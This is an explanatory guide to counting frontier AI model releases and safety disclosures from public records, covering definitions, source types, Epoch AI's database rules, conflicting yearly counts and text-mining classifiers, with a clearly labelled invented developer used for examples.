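# Counting frontier AI releases and safety disclosures from public sources

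## What public sources record about AI releases and safety

Counting AI releases from public sources means using press releases, news stories, developers' own documents and legal filings to work out how many models came out in a given period, which companies made them, and how many came with a public statement about safety. Researchers use these counts to measure the pace of development, journalists use them to check whether companies do less testing as they release more models, and regulators use them to see who has published what the law requires.

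People who count AI releases work from scattered text because nobody keeps a complete public register of AI models. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) noted in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that no dedicated government database of AI development and deployment existed. Parts of such a database have appeared since. Article 52(6) of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk (the most advanced tier), subject to trade secret protection.

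In China, companies must register generative AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and the internet regulator publishes the results. Cui (2025), in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, reported 64 registered services by December 2023 and 302 a year later. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the total at 748 by the end of 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* added 48 for January and February 2026. The total would be badly misleading as a count of model launches, because it counts services rather than models, and very few of these services can involve a leading model. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, listed only eight noteworthy frontier models worldwide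 as of March 2025, three of them Chinese.

### Terms

Tarn, the developer in the examples below, is invented, and so are its models and all the figures except the date beside o3.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release | The moment a model becomes usable by people outside its developer, at a stated level of access | Tarn opens Tarn-2 to paying customers on 3 March |
| Announcement | A developer's public statement that a model exists or is available; it may come before, with, after or without a release | Tarn writes on 20 February that Tarn-2 is coming |
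| Frontier model | A model among the most capable or most heavily trained of its time | OpenAI's o3 in March 2025 |
| Training compute | The number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training a model | Tarn-2 took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| System card | A developer's document on one model's capabilities, tests and safeguards; some developers call it a model card | Tarn publishes 40 pages on Tarn-2, with its hacking tests |
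| Safety framework | A developer's standing policy on how it will assess and manage severe risks across its models | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Text mining | Extracting structured records from large numbers of documents by software | A script reads 5,000 press releases and fills in developer, model and date |
| Precision | The share of flagged items that are correct | The script flags 50 press releases as launches and 40 of them are: 80% |
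| Recall | The share of correct items that the software flagged | The pile held 60 launches and the script caught 40: 67% |

Raising recall usually lowers precision, and vice versa. If Tarn's observers loosen the script to catch more launches, it will also flag more press releases about conferences and office openings.

"Frontier model" is the hardest term in the table to define. The companies that signed the 2024 Seoul commitments (discussed below) meant general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a model can stop qualifying when a competitor releases a better one. A 2023 US executive order used training compute instead. As Kolt and colleagues describe it, the order's reporting duty initially applied above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. A fixed number is easier to apply if the developer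 discloses its compute or somebody can estimate it. Bommasani and colleagues call such thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", which seems right for counting too, as long as whoever publishes the count also publishes the threshold.

### Four kinds of record

Developers announce releases in launch posts, press releases and product changelogs. They do this for commercial reasons, such as selling a product or responding to a rival's launch, and they choose the timing and wording. Most counts start with these announcements because they are public. But a company may replace one model version with another without announcing it.

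Reporters cover launches that editors think will interest readers, and much of the coverage retells an announcement. Most of it is free to read, though some trade outlets charge. News stories also leave out details. In July 2023, the White House announced safety promises by seven AI companies, and PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* repeated its statement that the companies would publicly report flaws and risks in their technology. In the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023), the companies promised these reports only for significant new public releases of models more powerful than any then on the market. A researcher working from the news story alone would record a much broader promise than the companies made.

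Secondary accounts can also disagree on basic facts. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to AI companies in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. A five-day discrepancy matters little in an annual count, but it matters more in a study of whether companies publish safety documents on launch day.

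System cards, safety frameworks and technical reports form the third kind of record. Developers write them, usually for more expert readers than those of a launch post, and choose what to make public. They may publish a system card because it is customary for a release, or prepare a document for a summit or in response to a questionnaire from an international body. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) states that the company prepared it ahead of the Paris AI Action Summit. Its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* is a set of questionnaire answers published on the OECD's website. These disclosures are voluntary, meaning that no law required them. However, OpenAI describes its newer Frontier Governance Framework as a public document focused on "specific regulatory obligations", so some documents of this kind may now exist because of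 a law.

Filings are documents that companies write under a reporting duty, a legal obligation to publish information or give it to an authority. Who can read a filing depends on the clause that requires it. Under the AI Act, as the European Commission explained in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, while other documentation goes to authorities or to firms that build on the model. A provider developing a model with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. That notice would be the most useful filing for counting frontier models, but it goes to the Commission rather than to the public.

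The late-August requests had the same split. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received requests because they had not published a training summary and had stayed out of the AI Office's informal compliance talks. This is a minimum count of companies without a published summary, because it excludes those that were talking to the Office. A second set of requests concerned model safety and security, and the Commission did not publicly name the recipients.

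### How the records came about

The model card is the oldest of these documents. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented at a conference in January 2019, because machine learning had no standard way to document how a trained model performs. Each released model would come with a record of one or two pages, in nine sections running from basic details and intended use to ethical considerations and caveats. Their main concern was fairness, and they wanted test results broken down by groups such as race, sex and age. Their two worked examples were a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. They did not include sections on weapons or hacking, which many system cards now cover at length.

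"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed a format with two features that still affect counts based on model cards. Developers may withhold proprietary details, and the "model date" field records when the developer built the model, so a researcher who uses it as the release date will date some launches too early.

Model cards caught on far beyond the large companies. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an early use of text mining on developers' documents, analysed about 32,000 cards and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded the models. The cards provide a lot of text for a program to analyse, but hardly any of it can concern frontier models.

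On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the White House's voluntary AI commitments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). They promised to publish reports covering safety evaluations, limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The companies kept some discretion over dangerous capabilities, agreeing to publish those evaluations "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose".

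The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text for a second round in September, has almost the same wording on reports but a different scope. The July promise covered models more powerful than the industry's frontier, while the September promise covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Suppose Tarn, whose best model trails the leaders, launches a better one that still trails them. Tarn would have promised a report under the September text but not under the July text. Anyone calculating the share of promised reports that appeared must first decide which text applies to each company.

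The first safety framework appeared in the same month, September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. The UK government meanwhile asked companies to publish their AI safety policies, as its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* mentions. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The text, preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), allows them to withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They still agreed to share more with trusted actors such as their home governments.

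In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR listed twelve companies with published frameworks. Ten of them were among the original sixteen signatories, and the other two, Magic and NVIDIA, were not. The six signatories missing from the list were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. It is defensible to report that ten of the sixteen were on METR's list, but premature to report that the other six broke their word, because METR decides what belongs on its list and a company may have published something that METR did not class as a frontier safety policy.

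Kolt and colleagues give a fair picture of what specialists thought was still missing in 2024. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports of harms that deployed AI systems had already caused, but it didn't cover near misses or anticipated risks. The US executive order required developers to provide "information, reports, or records" without specifying what those had to contain. It was also unclear whether companies should report a set number of days before deployment or once a model reached some level of capability. Kolt and colleagues proposed a secure channel that would give governments everything, including details of current and upcoming training runs. Competing developers and independent experts would receive only the parts about risks, harms and safeguards, since companies worry about trade secrets, reputation and lawsuits.

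The general public is not among the recipients in that scheme. If every company had adopted it in full, governments would know far more, but journalists might know no more than before. Writing for California's governor a year later, Bommasani and colleagues put more weight on publication and found that the industry still showed "systemic opacity in key areas".

By then the law was changing, though unevenly across jurisdictions. The US executive order created a reporting duty in 2023 but has since been rescinded. China's filing duty was already producing registrations in 2023. In the EU, duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to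 publish a safety framework on their websites, so part of the Seoul promise is now a legal duty for the companies the law covers.

### The order of work

Counting from these records takes five steps. The order matters because people who collect records before defining what to count tend to choose a definition that fits the records they have.

1. Define the unit. Tarn shows Tarn-2 to fifty companies in April, opens it to everyone in May and ships a smaller version in June, which could be one release, two or three. Official definitions help only so far. The European Commission holds that different stages of a model's development are not different models, and the AI Act's definition, which Open Future (2025) quotes, leaves out models in use only for research or prototyping before they reach the market.
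2. Collect the announcements and news stories, with a written record of where and how the search ran, so that someone else could repeat it.
3. Code each text, which means assigning it to categories by a codebook, a set of written rules. The rules have to settle, for instance, whether "we take safety seriously" counts as a safety disclosure, a public statement about how the developer tested or safeguarded a named model.
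4. Compare the coded announcements with system cards, safety frameworks and whatever legal filings are open. Tarn's launch post may leave out tests that its system card describes at length.
5. Correct for what the search missed. If a hand-checked sample puts the script's recall at 67% and the script found 40 launches, the better estimate is 40 divided by 0.67, or about 60. A launch that nobody wrote about cannot turn up in the sample either, so even 60 may be too low.

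## Deciding what counts as a release

Tarn was shown privately in April and opened to the public in May, and a smaller version followed in June. Counting by model family gives one release, counting each size separately gives two, and counting every new size and every widening of access gives three. If only access for the general public counts, the date of the first release moves from April to May.

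All of these answers are defensible, which is one reason published counts for the same year can differ severalfold. A codebook for counting releases has to specify what counts as one release, which developers to include, where "frontier" begins, what level of access is required, which markets count and which date to use.

### Families, versions and sizes

Developers often release several models at once. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, along with six "distillations", smaller models trained on R1's outputs. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of releases with downloadable weights, counts all seven models as one release.

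Research datasets tend to merge related versions of a model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) matches a launch of several model sizes to the highest score that any of them earned on a public leaderboard. Stanford's Foundation-Model Ecosystem Graph merges aliases and checkpoints (saved stages of one training run), according to *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025). The research organisation Epoch AI, whose database appears in *Data on AI Models* (2025), prefers the model in a family trained with the most compute and adds others only if they are notable in their own right. Its older manual, the *Epoch Database Guide*, explains that counting every small sibling would give one architecture too much weight in the statistics.

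Leaderboards list dated snapshots of a model separately, while these datasets merge them, so counting leaderboard rows means counting snapshots. For example, the Arena, where people vote on models' answers, has separate entries for "gpt-4-0314" and "gpt-4-0125-preview". Both appear in the charts of Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

There is a good case for recording each model separately and grouping models into families afterwards. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate EU training summaries for models in the same family, and AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* notes that these often differ in important ways, including the date the model reached the market. A researcher who recorded only the family would have to go back and find those dates.

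### Epoch AI's database

Many published counts start from Epoch AI's database, so its inclusion rules affect those counts. A model must learn from data, must have been trained, and must have reliable documentation of its existence and its relevance to machine learning. The database also includes models that the public cannot use, which it labels "unreleased", so not every entry is a release.

In autumn 2026 the database held 3,731 models, and Epoch AI classed 1,128 of them, or 30%, as notable. A model is notable if it meets any one of these criteria:

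- over 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater;
- more than a million people using it each month;
- the best results of its time on a task of real interest, usually shown by a benchmark that Epoch recognises;
- comparable importance in the history of AI;
- the judgement of Epoch's staff that it is at least as notable as models that meet the other criteria.

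The cost criterion gets stricter over time. If the most expensive model to date cost $300 million, a new one must have cost at least $3 million to qualify. For the benchmark criterion, Epoch recognises a benchmark if it has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue with the benchmark as a key result. Staff can also accept other convincing evidence. These rules are reasonable, but two careful people could apply them to the same model and disagree.

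Epoch finds models through literature reviews, conference papers, existing datasets, news coverage and the releases of leading developers. A program also searches Google for new models each week, and staff manually add models they find. Epoch aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but others may take months.

The older guide set the citation threshold at 1,000, but Epoch's documentation listed it as 5,000 by June 2026. The database's main page still gave 1,000 in autumn 2026, so a researcher who copied the rule from there would report the old threshold.

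Any citation criterion undercounts recent years, because citations take time to accumulate. A paper introducing a model that gains 1,000 citations a year would take about five years to pass 5,000, so in 2026 a model from 2020 would have qualified but an equally influential one from 2025 would not. Under the old threshold, it would have taken about one year. New models can still qualify immediately through benchmarks, cost or users, which helps commercial models more than academic ones. This may partly explain why Epoch had identified only one notable academic model from 2025, against 87 from industry, when Stanford HAI took its data.

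### Where the frontier starts

Counts above a fixed compute threshold grow quickly as training runs get larger. Epoch AI (2024) found two models above 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and more than 40 released in 2023. GPT-4 was the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP, in March 2023, and Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) extrapolates to between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. The median estimate for models above 10²⁶ FLOP is 81. By then, most models above 10²⁵ FLOP will probably be well behind the leaders.

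The compute figures are also uncertain. Epoch has a compute figure for only 38% of its models, and it labels an estimate "confident" if it is accurate within a factor of three. It inferred the figure for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, from benchmark scores. If Google used half that much, the model would fall below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Epoch gives no number for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 but places it above the threshold because the model outperformed GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then.

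A ranking avoids the crowding. Epoch labels a model "frontier" if it was among the largest by training compute when it came out. The cutoff was the top 10 in both September 2025 and July 2026, but the top 5 by October 2026. Epoch therefore tightened the rule, though a reader with two undated copies of the page could mistake this for a loosening. Epoch's changelog lists a clarification of the frontier criterion in May 2025, which is too early to be this change.

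To see what the change does, suppose the ten largest models so far took 50, 40, 30, 20, 15, 10, 8, 6, 5 and 4 units of compute. Six new models then come out in the order below.

| New model | Compute | Rank at release | Frontier under top 10 | Frontier under top 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12 | 6 | Yes | No |
| B | 45 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 9 | 9 | Yes | No |
| D | 25 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
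| E | 60 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| F | 7 | 13 | No | No |

The same six launches count as five frontier releases under the top 10 rule and three under the top 5 rule. If the second of two years with this same pattern were counted under the top 5 rule instead of the top 10 rule, releases would appear to fall by 40%.

The effect of changing from a top-10 to a top-5 rule depends on how fast compute is growing. If every new model is larger than all its predecessors, both rules count all of them. If models arrive in random order of size, the nth model has a 10/n chance of making the top 10 and a 5/n chance of making the top 5, so the expected count halves. Applying one rule to every year in a single download of the database makes the yearly counts comparable. Epoch's database had 138 models labeled as frontier in autumn 2026, which is not comparable with counts from before the change.

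### Which developers, which market

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts releases of large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. GovAI chose four developers (Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic) and collected 375 of their releases from June 2018 to May 2026. It compared availability in the US, the EU and the UK, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay. Other researchers gave feedback on the work, but it had no formal peer review.

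Of the 375 releases, 11% (about 41) reached the EU later than the US or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. An EU count under GovAI's rule would therefore be at most about 41 releases lower than the US count, and the gap would be smaller if most of those releases were late rather than missing.

GovAI lists 68 delays and non-releases. Since 11% and 7% of 375 add up to about 67, GovAI probably counts a model twice if it was late in both places. It tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, above all data protection law, and nine to other causes such as shortages of computing power or missing language support. The news article *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) is less careful and opens by attributing the full 11% to EU data protection rules.

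*GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) has a headline closer to GovAI's findings, though the evidence on the AI Act covers only a short period. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any releases, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the dataset, and enforcement began after the dataset ended.

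A model's release date can depend on both the market and the form of access. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached Europeans as a web app 71 days after Americans, but European developers got it through the API (the interface for building software on a model) on the same day as American developers. A European count based on web apps would therefore date the model more than two months later than one based on APIs.

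The choice of developers can matter as much as the choice of market. Stanford HAI credits the four companies in GovAI's dataset with 41 of the 95 notable models of 2025: 19 from OpenAI, 12 from Google, seven from Anthropic and three from Meta. Alibaba, which had 11, is not in the dataset. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* includes Alibaba but leaves out Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and Tencent, on the grounds that they made more minor releases for English-speaking audiences. Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax together had eight notable models in 2025.

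### Did releases fall in 2025?

The AI Index counts the notable models in a copy of Epoch's database taken on 12 February 2026. It lists 119 models for 2023, 98 for 2024 and 95 for 2025. Of the 95, 50 came from the United States, 30 from China and five from South Korea. A model belongs to a country if the paper introducing it has at least one author at an institution there, so international collaborations can count twice.

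Some accounts, including Data Party THU's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, give China 31 models. That piece doesn't mention Hong Kong, which has one model and a separate bar in the Index, so its total most likely combines the two. Thirty is the figure to cite for mainland China, and 31 is fine with a note about Hong Kong.

The change from 98 to 95 is too small to support a firm conclusion, because Epoch keeps adding models from past years and Stanford HAI warns that its totals may not match those in earlier editions. The revisions can be large. Stanford HAI states that counts fell in every major geographic area in 2025. If so, its revised figures for 2024 must be at least 51 for the US and 31 for China. Fudan University gives the 2024 figures as 40 and 15, so the two countries' combined total for that year would have grown from 55 to at least 82. China's count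 would also have fallen in 2025, rather than doubling from 15 as The Next Web (2026) reported.

The 2025 figure will probably grow too, as Epoch finds models it missed and citations build up. Three more models would erase the decline from 2024 if the 2024 count stayed the same.

By contrast, Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) counts a rising number of public frontier language models from ten leading developers, with 21 releases in 2023, 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025. It is a weak source because software generated it from one person's online tracker, and Keenable states that it does not verify such reports.

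| Count | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notable models worldwide, 2026 AI Index | 119 | 98 | 95 |
| US notable models, before revision for 2023 and 2024 | 61 | 40 | 50 |
| Chinese notable models, before revision for 2023 and 2024 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Public language models from ten developers, Keenable | 21 | 55 | 84 |

The second and third rows are misleading because they mix editions of the Index. They come from the same database as the first row, but they show a rise in 2025 where the consistent series shows a fall.

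Keenable's numbers show the opposite trend, but they don't establish that a looser rule caused the difference. The rule is looser in that a model needs no citations or benchmark record to be counted, but it is also narrower because it excludes universities, image and audio models, and every company outside the ten. Both series could be right, because the big developers may have released more language models while everyone else released fewer notable models.

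GovAI's dataset would allow a cleaner test of the trend because it covers four companies under one rule for eight years. However, its published summary gives only the total of 375 releases, and an average of 47 a year cannot settle the trend. The total does suggest that GovAI's rule is looser than Keenable's. Keenable counts 116 releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over almost the same period. Meta, the fourth company, is not among the five developers whose totals Keenable lists. If those are the five largest, Meta can add at most 21 releases, bringing the total to no more than 137. GovAI probably counts many smaller versions and updates that Keenable skips.

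Counting only models that took the outright lead on one benchmark index is a stricter rule, and it gives a third pattern, in which releases sped up sharply in 2025 and have partly slowed since. Keenable also used a list of 27 such models. The average gap between new leaders, over the latest five, fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 at the end of 2025, then rose to 28 by July 2026.

The loosest counts include every model on record. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, reports that new American models grew to "close to 2,000 in 2025". The heading above that sentence describes the numbers as cumulative, which must be right, since Epoch's whole database held fewer than 4,000 models from all countries and years. A hurried journalist could report either 50 or 2,000 as the number of American models in 2025.

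### Access and dates

Epoch's database has a single date field for "the publication, announcement, or release date of the model". Epoch enters the 15th if it knows only the month, and 1 July if it knows only the year. This barely affects annual counts, but it may create a false bump in July on a monthly chart. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* uses the date of the announcement on the developer's website where possible, which works well for studying how markets react to news but less well for studying when people could use a model.

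*Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends recording four milestones for each model: the announcement, hosted access (use through the developer's own service), publication of the weights, and deployment by particular kinds of user. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and opened hosted access on 16 July 2026, then published the weights on 27 July. This counts as one release, dated 16 July for most purposes and 27 July for a study of what people can run on their own machines.

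Anthropic's Claude Mythos is harder to classify. According to GovAI, no publicly released model reached the EU or UK late in the first five months of 2026, but developers gave several models only to selected organisations, under what GovAI calls trusted-access programmes. Mythos was one of them. Mythos compares with Kimi K3 as follows, up to the end of May 2026.

| What counts as a release | Claude Mythos, to 31 May 2026 | Kimi K3 |
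| --- | --- | --- |
| First use by anyone outside the developer | 1, between January and May 2026 | 1, on 16 July 2026 |
| Access for the general public | 0 | 1, on 16 July 2026 |
| Downloadable weights | 0 | 1, on 27 July 2026 |
| Every new stage of access | 1, between January and May 2026 | 2, on 16 and 27 July 2026 |

The AI Index would give another answer. Its "unreleased" label covers models open only to their developers or select partners, and these still count towards the yearly total if they are notable. Mythos could therefore raise the 2026 count of notable models without raising the count of models the public can use. If the count will later be matched with safety disclosures, it seems better to include releases to selected customers and record the level of access for each. Otherwise the count would miss models that outsiders were already using, perhaps with access limited because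 the developer thought a wider release too risky.

Developers can also withdraw access to a model after release. GovAI reports that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable, which had been widely available, and Mythos, which had been available to trusted users. These withdrawals lower a count of currently available models by two but don't change a count of launches. If a developer later restores a model unchanged, it makes sense to keep the original release date and record the gap. The codebook also needs a rule for whether a model restored with different safeguards counts as a new version.

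All of this is easier to handle in a table with one row per model version and separate columns for each date, level of access and market. Readers can then apply each rule above as a filter, and use a different one if they disagree with the chosen rule.

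## Finding launches in press releases and news

The better-known counts of frontier models rely largely on hand-compiled lists, such as Epoch AI's database. Its coverage is most thorough for language and vision models since 2018, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, and probably worse in fields such as audio generation. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a finance paper, uses a calendar of releases in which each model's name links to a source. Compiling lists by hand works for a few dozen launches, but it gets slow when a count has to cover many small developers or several languages, and other people can't easily repeat it.

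Software can do most of the reading, but someone still has to choose the sources, write a query, decide what counts as a launch report, extract the details, merge reports of the same launch and check the result. Economists have counted other kinds of products from published notices since the 1980s, first by reading trade journals and later by using neural networks. They ran into several problems that also affect AI counts.

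### The precedent in trade journals

In 1984 Keith Edwards and Theodore Gordon of the Futures Group, a consultancy, reported on 8,074 innovations that reached the American market in 1982. They worked from new-product notices in trade journals. According to *Business Intellectual Property Protection*, which summarises research for the US Small Business Administration, they found 2.4 times as many innovations per employee in small firms as in large ones.

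The economists Zoltan Acs and David Audretsch based a series of studies on these data. *Innovation and Small Firms* used two of the agency's databases to describe how much small firms contribute to innovation. Their later survey of the field, *Entrepreneurship, Innovation and Technological Change* (2005), concluded that new and small firms play a key role in technological change, at least in some industries and places. Many economists had previously believed that large corporations drive it.

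Kleinknecht, Reijnen and Smits (1993) closely followed the American design in *Collecting Literature-based Innovation Output Indicators. The Experience in the Netherlands*. They collected every product innovation in the full 1989 volumes of their journals. They assumed that firms want publicity for new products and that editors choose sensibly among the press releases they receive. Coombs, Narandren and Richards (1996) compiled similar data for the United Kingdom in *A literature-based innovation output indicator*.

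*Issues in measuring innovation* (van der Panne, 2007) reviews doubts about whether all firms are equally likely to announce new products. Coombs and colleagues argued that large firms may be less inclined to announce products in journals, and Italian researchers added that large firms trade internationally and so need domestic journals less. If they were right, the method favours small firms, and part of the 2.4 ratio may come from the choice of source. The method also undercounts innovations in industries without a suitable journal, and improvements to internal processes, which firms have no reason to advertise. Counts rise as researchers add journals, and a change in editorial policy can look like a change in innovation.

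Van der Panne tested the method on 43 Dutch trade journals. To count, a notice had to identify the firm and a feature that set the product apart from earlier versions or substitutes. Every announcing firm then received a questionnaire. Of the 1,056 firms that replied, 658, or 62%, had imported the product instead of developing it in the Netherlands. The imported share ranged from zero to 100% across industries, with no pattern to support a standard correction, so the only option was to check where each product came from.

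The journals also missed most innovators. Among the kinds of firms that both sources covered, a national innovation survey found 3,517 innovators, 23 times the 152 found in the journals. The survey covered 1994 to 1996 and the journals 2000 to 2002, but the different years can hardly explain so large a gap. Even so, the two groups of firms had similar distributions across industries and sizes, and van der Panne saw no sign that journals favoured small firms.

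Trade journals therefore gave a reasonable sample of Dutch innovators but greatly undercounted them. The shortfall should be much smaller for frontier models, because reporters follow the leading AI companies far more closely than they follow Dutch furniture makers. But the problem of imported products is almost the same. Cloud companies issue press releases when they start offering another company's model, and a script that treats the company in the headline as the developer will count each of these as a launch.

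### Choosing sources

No single source covers everything, and each tends to produce its own kind of error.

| Source | What it adds | Usual error | Symptom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers' newsrooms and blogs | The developer's own wording and date | The search covers only developers that somebody already knew about | No new developer appears all year |
| Press-release wires, which distribute companies' announcements for a fee | Smaller companies | Resellers count as developers | Companies appear with launches but have no models of their own |
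| News databases, such as GDELT (free) or Factiva (paid) | Developers nobody thought to follow, in several languages | Many sites carry the same press release | The number of launches rises when the database adds news sites |
| Developers' model lists and changelogs | Version changes that got no publicity | Dated versions count as new models | Many launches have no press coverage at all |

It makes sense to start with the newsrooms and changelogs of the developers that matter most, then search a news database for the rest. Companies edit their model lists and remove retired models, so the script should save a dated copy of each page. Otherwise a later search may find fewer launches for the same period.

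An English-only search is risky because nearly a third of Stanford HAI's notable models for 2025 were Chinese. The largest Chinese developers usually announce in English too, so the search would probably not miss all their launches, but it might find some late. One sign of this problem is that several developers' models appear on leaderboards before the script finds any announcement. Another is that the script repeatedly dates launches from one country a day or two later than the developers' own sites do.

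Translated search terms can be too broad. The common Chinese verb *fabu* can mean releasing a product, publishing a report or announcing a decision, so a literal translation of "release" will return many texts unrelated to launches.

### Writing the query

*New Products*, a preliminary paper by Mukherjee, Pellegrino and colleagues, is the closest precedent for automating the search. It estimates how much new products add to the US economy. One of its two sources was a commercial database of corporate events. They kept headlines containing words such as "launch", "unveil", "introduce", "release", "upgrade" or "new", and dropped those with words such as "drill" and "explore", which usually concerned oil and mining.

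Most of those launch words would work for AI, although "upgrade" will bring in many small updates. The exclusions would need to change, since AI companies often invite customers to "explore" their products. Anyone adapting a query from one industry to another should test it before relying on it.

Their second source was Factiva. They began with 660,958 articles from 1989 to 2015 that Factiva had filed under new products and services, and kept only the 326,398 that named a listed firm in the title or the first 50 words. A similar rule suits AI news, because a story about one company's launch often goes on to compare the model with rivals. Without the rule, a story about Tarn's new model might also count as a launch by every competitor it mentions.

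A query that contains the names of known developers is precise but cannot find new ones. A second query can find them by combining launch words with terms such as "language model" and "open weights" instead of company names. It will return far more irrelevant texts, so to save time, a person can read only the results about companies not yet on the list and add any real developers to the first query.

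### Separating models from other announcements

AI companies announce many things besides models, which can skew a count of launches. *How Anthropic won the PR Narrative but Google kept the Volume* (Lundy, 2026), an analyst's comparison of AI companies in the first seven months of 2026, includes a table whose title refers to press releases but whose tally combines major announcements, model releases and technical papers. Google led, helped by updates across Gemini, its smaller Gemma models and the Android operating system. OpenAI's busy July included several safety frameworks as well as GPT-5.6.

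Lundy's account of Anthropic's summer lists the launch of Claude Sonnet 5, the redeployment of Fable 5 and the introduction of the Claude Code agent. Of these three announcements, only the first is clearly of a new model. Fable 5 was returning after a withdrawal, and Claude Code is a product built on Anthropic's models.

The ranking of companies can change too. OpenAI was ahead of Google in Stanford HAI's count of notable models for 2025, but Google came first in Lundy's tally. The two counts cover different years, and notability is a demanding test, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a company with a phone operating system, a search engine and an office suite will probably look more productive in a count of announcements than in a count of models.

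Instructions for classifying the texts, whether by people or software, need to name the kinds of news most often mistaken for launches. For AI, a workable test is whether the text reports that people outside the developer can now use a newly named model or version. A new app feature, a price cut, a partnership or a benchmark result would not count. A promise of a future model would not count either, but the date of the promise is worth recording as an announcement.

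Previews cause the most trouble. Some are demonstrations that nobody outside the company can use, and counting them makes the same release appear twice, a few weeks apart. But discarding every text with the word "preview" would miss real releases. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* includes Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview in its calendar, dated 28 November 2024. This was a release despite its name, because it had open weights that people could download.

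### Training and testing a classifier

Mukherjee and colleagues recruited 31 undergraduates to label articles through a phone app. Two students saw each article and decided whether it discussed a major new product. They were to ignore repeat showings at trade fairs and minor updates, especially to software. They also had to judge each product by the standards of its year, so that its later success would not affect the label.

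The two students in each pair agreed on 76% of articles, but chance alone would have made them agree on about 57% if both said yes at the average rate that the paper's figures imply, about 31%. The researchers kept only the 15,160 articles where both students agreed, 3,762 of which were launches. They used these articles to train a neural network, which then picked out 79,444 distinct announcements. On labelled articles held back from training, its precision was 93% and its recall 86%.

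Those two figures probably overstate how well the program does on the full collection. The test used only articles on which two people had agreed, and the program would presumably do worse on the ones they disagreed on. For an AI count, it would be better to have a third reader settle disagreements and keep those articles in the test set.

Precision also depends on how common launches are among the texts being classified. Launches made up 25% of the labelled articles, and with 93% precision and 86% recall the network must have wrongly flagged about 2% of the rest. Suppose Tarn's observers run an equally good classifier on 5,000 press releases that contain 60 AI launches. It would find about 52 of them but also flag about 106 of the other 4,940 texts, so precision would fall to 33%. A narrower query would help, and so would reading all 158 flagged texts, which would take perhaps a day.

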